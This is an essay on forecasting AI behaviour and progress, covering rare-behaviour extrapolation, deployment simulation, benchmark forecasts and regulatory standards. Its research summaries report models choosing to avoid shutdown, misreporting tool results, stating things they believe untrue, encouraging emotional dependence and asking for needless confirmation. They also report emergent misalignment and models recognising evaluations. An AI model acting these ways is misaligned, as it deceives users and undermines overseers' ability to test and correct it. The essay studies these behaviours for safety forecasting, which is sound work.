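The rate also depends on how long and how hard the developer trains. With insecure code, models had on average learned 93% of the task before broad misalignment appeared, so stopping early often avoided it. In GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment with little loss of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules and found no strong case of better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

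*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a forecast based only on the smallest model can predict a change in the wrong direction. The researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own outputs and measured the change in how often the models complied with harmful requests. The increase grew steadily with model size, from 0.6 billion parameters to 32 billion, but in the smallest model compliance could fall.

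Small faulty models are therefore good for showing that a fault is possible and for testing remedies, but they are poor evidence of how often the fault would occur in a large model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that only a larger experiment can establish whether such results carry over, which is another instance of the extrapolator's circle.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

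A developer can also keep the model fixed and extrapolate from a small number of queries to a large one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Ordinary tests record only whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate, for each query, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. A query that failed to produce one today might still do so once in a million attempts. The method then has three steps:

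1. Rank the test queries by this probability, p, and keep the ten highest.
2. Convert each probability to −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

A straight line on this plot means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest, a one-in-100 query, has a probability of one in a million. The riskiest, a one-in-1,000 query, has a probability of one in 63,000. With logarithms to base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4.8, a factor of 0.8. (For simplicity, the example uses two of the ten points.)

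| Number of queries | −log p for the riskiest | Probability of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.80 | 1 in 63,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.84 | 1 in 6,900 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.07 | 1 in 1,200 | Forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few riskiest queries. If the riskiest query had been measured at one in 100,000 instead, a 1.6-fold difference, the forecast in the last row would be about one in 3,000, a 2.5-fold difference.

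Many small risks can also add up even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each had a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer would be 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk by drawing simulated queries from the measured and extrapolated probabilities.

To test the method, researchers generated queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information from Anthropic's Claude models. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the converted probabilities, had an average error of 2.4, or about 250-fold.

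The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 50-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3,000-fold on average. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

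Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which researchers can calculate directly from the model's word probabilities, but real answers can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled complete answers and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

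They also applied it to misaligned actions, such as choosing to avoid being shut down. They asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions with up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Predictions of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. The second figure matters more because it covers the cases in which a developer has not yet seen the problem.

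These forecasts of frequency apply only to queries like those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users ask different things, or when attackers adapt to the model. Their largest extrapolation covered about a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would be a millionfold increase.

### Forecasts compared with actual use

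Williams and colleagues compared forecasts of a new model's behaviour with its behaviour in real use. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with the previous model, removes the previous model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of replacements that show it. The same grader later checks the new model's real conversations.

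The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts before its release in March 2026. They revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows the final forecasts for five behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
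| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive because they were close even though the rates changed a great deal, but the last was 21 times too low. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better on average than the no-change baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. It did better than the baseline on 11 behaviours and worse on nine.

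Williams and colleagues emphasise the behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, where the simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these large changes. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and selecting them afterwards guarantees that the no-change forecast performs poorly.

Forecast and actual rates had a reported correlation of 0.91 across three models, but some behaviours are much more common than others in every model, so a forecast of no change can also correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change, both on a logarithmic scale.

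The simulation has a clearer advantage over OpenAI's older tests, which use conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. In the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the older tests did so in seven. The simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately for six of nine kinds of forbidden content.

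Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real settings, such as how the model's tools worked. By simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the researchers could separate the effect of these differences from that of changes in what users asked. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI can probably fix much of this problem, but the rates it is trying to predict will still change. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models.

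The later record is incomplete. OpenAI also published estimates for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare them with the actual rates. One of its forecasts for GPT-5.6 was that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Such forecasts are useful only if the company keeps the measurement fixed long enough to check them.

Outsiders can't see the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the forecasts were still right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. This is a rough guide, but outsiders can use it without the developer's cooperation.

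Deployment simulation can estimate how often fairly common behaviours will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, yet it would occur about 100 times in a billion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, but that wouldn't reveal failures that arise only when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

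### Tests that a model can recognise

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

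A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in it. But even without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. AI monitors also judged that such thoughts affected its decisions more often in those tests than in the simulations.

Good results in an obvious test are weaker evidence than bad ones. If a model misbehaves, the developer learns that the behaviour can occur, but good behaviour is less informative about how the model will behave when nothing looks like a test. Running more tests of the same kind won't help.

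Simulation reduces this problem, but graders still have to detect misconduct in the replies. For several behaviours, including deception, they relied on the model's written reasoning. If later models reason less openly, the forecast and measured rates could both be too low, and the forecast would still look accurate.

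## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Several sets of AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Most forecasters since 2022 have underestimated progress, although the best-known scenario, AI 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. The most accurate forecasts so far have come from pooling many people's predictions for a single year.

### One-year forecasts of benchmark scores

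Late in 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, invited people to forecast what would happen in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they already followed AI closely. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

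The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks, with each median's skill score in the last column. The starting scores include the results OpenAI announced for its o3 model while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
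| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

All five median forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change. The Cybench forecast missed by 20 points and the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 7, but the Cybench forecast had more skill because the Cybench score rose by 47 points and the SWE-bench Verified score rose by 9. The SWE-bench Verified forecast would have a skill of 0.73 if measured from the 55% score that some respondents saw before the o3 update.

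Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting their results on a hacking test if high scores would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected the score to climb and then level off at around 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had done.

The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, so the two groups' errors largely cancelled. Also, OpenAI measured the starting score, while Epoch AI, which tends to get somewhat lower scores, measured the outcome. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

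Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks did contain it, which suggests excellent calibration, though fewer than four in ten respondents gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful ones. The hundreds of ranges were also for only five outcomes, and the share that contained the outcome varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

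### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts from 2022 did much worse. That year the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that have been resolved.

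Four of the outcomes concerned AI: high scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

One such surprise would be weak evidence against the forecasters. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that would probably be wrong about all four. With complete dependence, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, which would still reflect poorly on the forecasts, but much less so.

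Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, and both rules suit such questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than the no-change rule, but no evidence that they were more accurate than the trend rule.

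The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper than it was.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and others (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, including Todd's own, with actual results. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. The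 score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, and AI reached 53% a year before that date.

Todd blames two mistakes. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd also failed to see that, when a benchmark is new, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will expect the next step to be about 2 points when it may be 10.

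Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters who correct an underestimate can overshoot. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. After METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative, and guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours. By November, the leading models had reportedly reached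 about a working week, or 40 hours. At the latest doubling time, reaching 100 hours would take almost five more months. Unless the newest models have much longer horizons, Cotra's first forecast was too low and the revised one too high.

### Milestones, scenarios and their graders

In January, Cotra also chose ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing five of them by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing each of the other five. In August, Cotra scored them on Planned Obsolescence with a lot of help from the AI models Fable and Sol.

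| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player after 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Organising | A child's party for about 20 | Unclear | A wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | A fairly coherent 4-minute film | Close | A 10-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
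| Making games | A simple visual novel | Probably done | A text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Maths | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. Progress was clearly ahead of schedule in maths, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and organising. The table only loosely supports that estimate. Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would manage about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. By mid-August it had clearly managed two, or four with generous scoring, with a third of the year left.

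Such forecasts can be hard to score, as the party and the journal paper show. AI seems able to do each part of organising a party, but Cotra knew of no case where it had done the whole job, possibly because nobody wanted to pay for the setup. AI had proved results that might merit a top journal, but some people doubted that it could write the paper. Cotra counted that forecast as beaten "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly about the mathematics when she made it.

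AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, assessed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast overall as in the scenario, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

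That 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They sensibly averaged by category so that computing power would not dominate the grade. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

Correcting the forecast itself made a similar difference. The time horizon for 80% success was growing at 66% of the pace shown in a graph that accompanied the scenario, but the graph contained an error. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in the central model trajectory that the project had meant to show.

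In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note raising the estimate of the pace to about 75%, and by August the project's estimate was 70–90%. The August evaluation no longer included the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been far off.

In 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from AI 2027 listed 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and 22 as "emerging" or not yet testable. The success rate is 51% of all the predictions, or 87% of those with a clear verdict.

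By November, the AI Futures Project had changed its view again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, most of which METR attributed to AI. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In August, even the project's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

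This counts against the model, but METR's estimate is uncertain, and a true value near the bottom of its range would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless made their forecasts much earlier. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has the longest of these records. It has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, rating 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Grading them in public is good practice, but the 48% success rate is hard to interpret without probabilities for the predictions, because it would be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones.

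### Are real-world effects harder to forecast than benchmarks?

Epoch AI concluded that respondents to the 2025 survey were mostly right about benchmark scores and had mixed results on everything else. Their clearest miss was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained that figure.

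Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the end-of-2024 total at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold, so better data would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

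Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. The median forecast of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. On weapons, respondents were right that models would struggle to invent new threats, but the level could also rise if models gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

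Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose from 0.45% to only about 0.6%, which gives the forecast a skill score of about −7.

These results support Epoch AI's conclusion less than they first appear to. The revenue forecast was off by almost half, but its skill relative to a forecast of no change was 0.44, higher than the SWE-bench forecast's 0.23. The forecasts of risk levels would also easily beat a forecast that no level would rise.

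Other records show the opposite pattern. AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project reports that it reached about $20 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That forecast's skill was −3.2, so predicting no change would have been much more accurate. In the independent tracker, predictions about security and government likewise ran ahead of schedule, while most predictions about capabilities ran behind.

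The expert panel also did badly at forecasting benchmark results, and its forecasts of AI's consequences were mixed. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. This was worth getting right because some people were predicting upheaval, although a forecast of no change would also have been correct.

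How fast something grew seems to explain the 2025 results better than whether it was a benchmark or a consequence. Respondents underestimated the three things that grew most (revenue, Cybench and OSWorld) and overestimated the two that grew least (SWE-bench Verified and public concern). This pattern doesn't help forecasters much, because anything that grows unexpectedly fast is underestimated by definition, and nobody knows beforehand which things those will be.

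Revenue also has no maximum, so a revenue forecast can be too low by any amount. A forecast of 88% on a benchmark can be at most 12 points too low, which accounts for some of the apparent accuracy of benchmark forecasts.

### What so short a record can establish

Nearly all the detailed results concern 2025 and 2026, and many of the errors have the same cause. Anyone who expected the faster progress of 2024 to fade would have forecast too low on maths, programming and revenue alike. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey tend to rise together across models. If the errors in the five forecasts had a correlation of 0.5, the forecasts would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. A method that did well in these two years may have done so only because it suited a period of rapid growth.

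Choosing the best forecaster afterwards has the same weakness. Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, and it has done better than most of its rivals. But many people published forecasts in early 2025, ranging from very slow progress to very fast, and some were bound to be close.

The questions are also a biased sample. Cotra chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that such tasks are also easier for AI. Both training an AI and scoring a forecast work best when a computer can check the answer. Progress on messy work with no clear measure of success, such as planning a wedding, may therefore be slower than these records suggest, and forecasters' accuracy on such work is largely unknown.

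Cotra, Todd, the AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report all graded their own forecasts. They seem candid, since each reports serious misses, but many of the verdicts required judgement. For example, AI 2027 predicted that no AI in ordinary use would misbehave as badly in 2025 as some had in 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo call the later "MechaHitler" incident a potential counterexample, but they left the verdict open because users had prompted some of the behaviour. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of the forecasters test the influential models, and that forecasting bodies be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

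Forecasters' short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later.

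Revisions are one of the few ways to check a forecast before its date arrives. A forecaster who uses all the evidence should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, since any predictable change should already be in the forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier from one year's survey to the next, and that dates from other forecasting methods have also mostly moved earlier over the past five years. This suggests that many forecasters were slow to respond to the evidence, though by now they may have moved their dates far enough, or too far. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

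## How accurate an extrapolation must be for a given decision

Forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong by months or years, and an age-progressed face is usually a worse guide than an old photograph. People may still be right to act on such extrapolations, because some decisions need much less accuracy than others. A 30% chance of rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella but a poor reason to cancel a wedding. The two decisions differ in how bad it is to act needlessly compared with failing to act when needed.

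### The probability at which action is worthwhile

Suppose an action would prevent a harm if it is coming and achieve nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that the harm is coming, C the loss from acting needlessly, and L the net loss from failing to act when needed. L is the damage the action would have prevented minus the loss the action itself would have caused.

Someone who acts regrets it only if there was no harm to prevent, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C. Someone who does nothing regrets it only if the harm arrives, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × L. Acting is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

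p > C ÷ (C + L).

If acting needlessly and failing to act when needed are equally bad, the probability threshold for acting is 50%. If failing to act is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. When the action costs the same whether or not it turns out to be needed, the losses from the two mistakes add up to the damage the action would prevent, so the threshold is the cost of the action divided by that damage.

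Suppose the police are deciding whether to publish an age-progressed image of a missing woman. They expect it to produce 50 false tips, which would take $6,000 of officers' time to check, and they value finding her at $3 million. Let p be the chance that someone would recognise her from the image but not from the old photograph. Publishing is worthwhile if p is above 6,000 ÷ 3,000,000, or 0.2%. Putting a price on a person's return is uncomfortable, but a higher price would only lower this threshold.

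This calculation would justify publishing almost any image if a bad one only wasted time. Charman and Carol's results suggest that a bad image can also stop people from recognising the right person. If q is the chance of that, publishing is worthwhile only when p − q exceeds 0.2%. An image that helps in 1% of cases and hurts in 2% is therefore not worth publishing, however little it costs to print.

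The same image can justify checking a tip without justifying an arrest. Suppose the image is of a fugitive, and 1 in 1,000 of the 100,000 men about his age in a city resemble it. Even if the fugitive is certain to live there and to resemble the image, a man who looks like it has only about a 1% chance of being him. That chance is well worth two hours of an officer's time. But if arresting the wrong man is ten times as bad as leaving the right one free for now, an arrest requires at least a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91%, that the man is the fugitive.

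### Delaying a model's release

Suppose a company extrapolates from smaller models and estimates a 1% chance that its next model could give real help to someone building a weapon. If the model can do this and the company releases it with the present safeguards, the expected damage is $10 billion. Delaying the release by a month would cost $100 million and give the company time to strengthen the safeguards and prevent half the damage. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance is above $100 million ÷ $5 billion, or 2%, so a 1% forecast does not justify it.

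Extra tests are justified at a much lower chance of harm. If they cost $1 million and would reveal the ability in time for the company to delay, they are worth running when that chance is above about 0.02%.

Publicly stating that the model is safe is riskier than releasing it, because other people may drop their own precautions. Suppose a false statement would add $50 billion of damage, while withholding a true one would lose $50 million in sales. The company should then withhold the statement if the chance that it is false is above 0.1%.

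| Decision | Cost if needless | Net loss if needed but not done | Threshold | Justified by a 1% forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run extra tests | $1 million | $4.9 billion | 0.02% | Yes |
| Delay the release by a month | $100 million | $4.9 billion | 2% | No |
| Withhold a statement of safety | $50 million | $50 billion | 0.1% | Yes |

These figures are invented, but they show how accurate the forecast has to be. Any probability between 0.1% and 2% leads to the same three decisions, so the company gains nothing by refining its estimate within that range. If it can't tell whether the chance is 0.5% or 10%, it knows enough to run the tests but not enough to decide about the delay.

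The thresholds also indicate how much to spend on finding out more. At a 1% chance of harm, releasing on schedule carries an expected loss of $49 million. An infallible test would remove that loss, so it would be worth $49 million. At 2%, it would be worth $98 million. At 0.01%, it would be worth about $500,000, which is less than the tests cost.

One weakness of the rule is that it assumes the stated probabilities are accurate. If events to which a company gives a 1% chance have happened 5% of the time, it should use 5%, and in this example it should delay. Another weakness is that the result depends on whose losses are counted. If a company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own threshold for the delay is 20%, ten times the threshold for society.

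L must include only the damage that the action would prevent. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under each of several policies. Counting only preventable damage also limits an awkward feature of the rule, that a large enough catastrophe seems to justify any action at any probability. An action with no realistic chance of preventing the catastrophe has an L of zero or less, however terrible the catastrophe.

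### What courts require

Courts have long decided when experts may draw conclusions that go beyond their data. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Since it was amended in December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions. The expert must have sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case.

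The leading case on the rule, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), was itself about extrapolation. Two families argued that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and their experts relied partly on studies of animals. The Supreme Court listed some questions for judges to consider:

- Can people test the method, and have they done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
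- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude expert testimony if there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". An electrician had blamed his lung cancer partly on industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive injected doses. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony.

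Most forecasters of AI ability would struggle to answer the question about error rates. They can usually give a curve's error on the models used to fit it, but seldom the error of similar forecasts over a similar gap. The question about standards is almost as hard, because two analysts can choose different curves, benchmarks and starting dates without breaking any accepted rule.

The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology set a stricter test in its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. For methods that rely on an examiner's judgement to compare features, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets, it wanted "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge many samples whose true source the researchers know. It held that neither long experience nor good professional practice could replace such studies.

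The council also wanted courts to hear the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate. In the larger of two fingerprint studies, examiners wrongly declared a match about once in 604 comparisons, but the rate could plausibly have been as high as one in 306. The other study gave an upper limit of one in 18. For bullets and cartridge cases, the council found only one suitable study, with an upper limit of one in 46. It concluded that the evidence fell short because nobody had reproduced that study. Prosecutors objected, and the Justice Department declined to adopt the recommendations on what courts should admit.

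The recognition experiment by Provenzano and colleagues was close to a black-box study of age progression. AI forecasting has nothing comparable. In a similar study, many independent forecasters would apply the same method to many models whose results they hadn't seen, and the researchers would publish every miss.

### What drug regulators require

Drug regulators are more willing than courts to accept extrapolation, because refusing it also harms patients. If every drug needed full trials in children, many children would go without treatment or get doses that nobody had studied. In 2024 ICH, an international body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, adopted guideline E11A on extrapolation to children.

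Under E11A, a company first argues in writing that the disease, the drug's action and the response to treatment are similar enough in children and in the source population, usually adults. The company must list the gaps in that argument and plan how to fill them. How much new evidence it needs depends on the remaining uncertainty. If the similarity is well established, the company may only need to find doses that give children the same drug levels in the blood as adults. If the similarity is doubtful, it may have to run a controlled trial in children. Evidence that a drug works in adults doesn't settle whether it is safe for a growing child, so the guideline treats safety separately.

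An AI developer could write the same kind of argument, stating which features of the small models should carry over to the large one, giving the evidence for each, and listing the tests that would expose a difference. Forecasters usually give the curve without this argument. It is most important for forecasts of behaviour, because the misalignment that researchers produced by training models on insecure code appeared mainly in the largest models. A similarity argument based on small models would have failed in that case.

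ICH's guideline Q1E, adopted in 2003, sets unusually explicit limits on extrapolating a medicine's shelf life. A company stores samples under normal conditions and measures how they change, and keeps others at a higher temperature for six months to speed up any decay. How far the company may extrapolate depends on both results. The table gives the most generous limits for products kept at room temperature.

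| Result of the stress test | Longest shelf life allowed | With 12 months of normal data | With 36 months of normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant change at high temperature | Twice the period observed, but at most 12 months beyond it | 24 months | 48 months |
| Significant change at high temperature, none at an intermediate one | 1.5 times the period observed, but at most 6 months beyond it | 18 months | 42 months |
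| Significant change at the intermediate temperature | No extrapolation | 12 months | 36 months |

The company must confirm even the permitted extension with real data as the samples age. In April 2025, ICH published a draft that would merge Q1E and its companion guidelines into a single text.

Those numbers aren't suitable for AI, because chemists understand why tablets decay, heat speeds up many of the same reactions that occur at room temperature, and a tablet's formula doesn't change every few months. But three features of the guideline would improve AI forecasts: a maximum distance stated in advance, a stress test that can shorten it, and a duty to check the result later. The closest thing to a stress test for AI is to give today's model more computing power, better tools and more training than it has in ordinary use. If its abilities jump, a forecast based on ordinary use should cover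 a shorter period.

### What the EU asks of AI companies

The European Union's Code of Practice makes forecasting part of AI regulation, although companies sign it voluntarily as one way to comply with the AI Act. The newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave 2 August as the date for full enforcement.

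The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires companies to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. Companies must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

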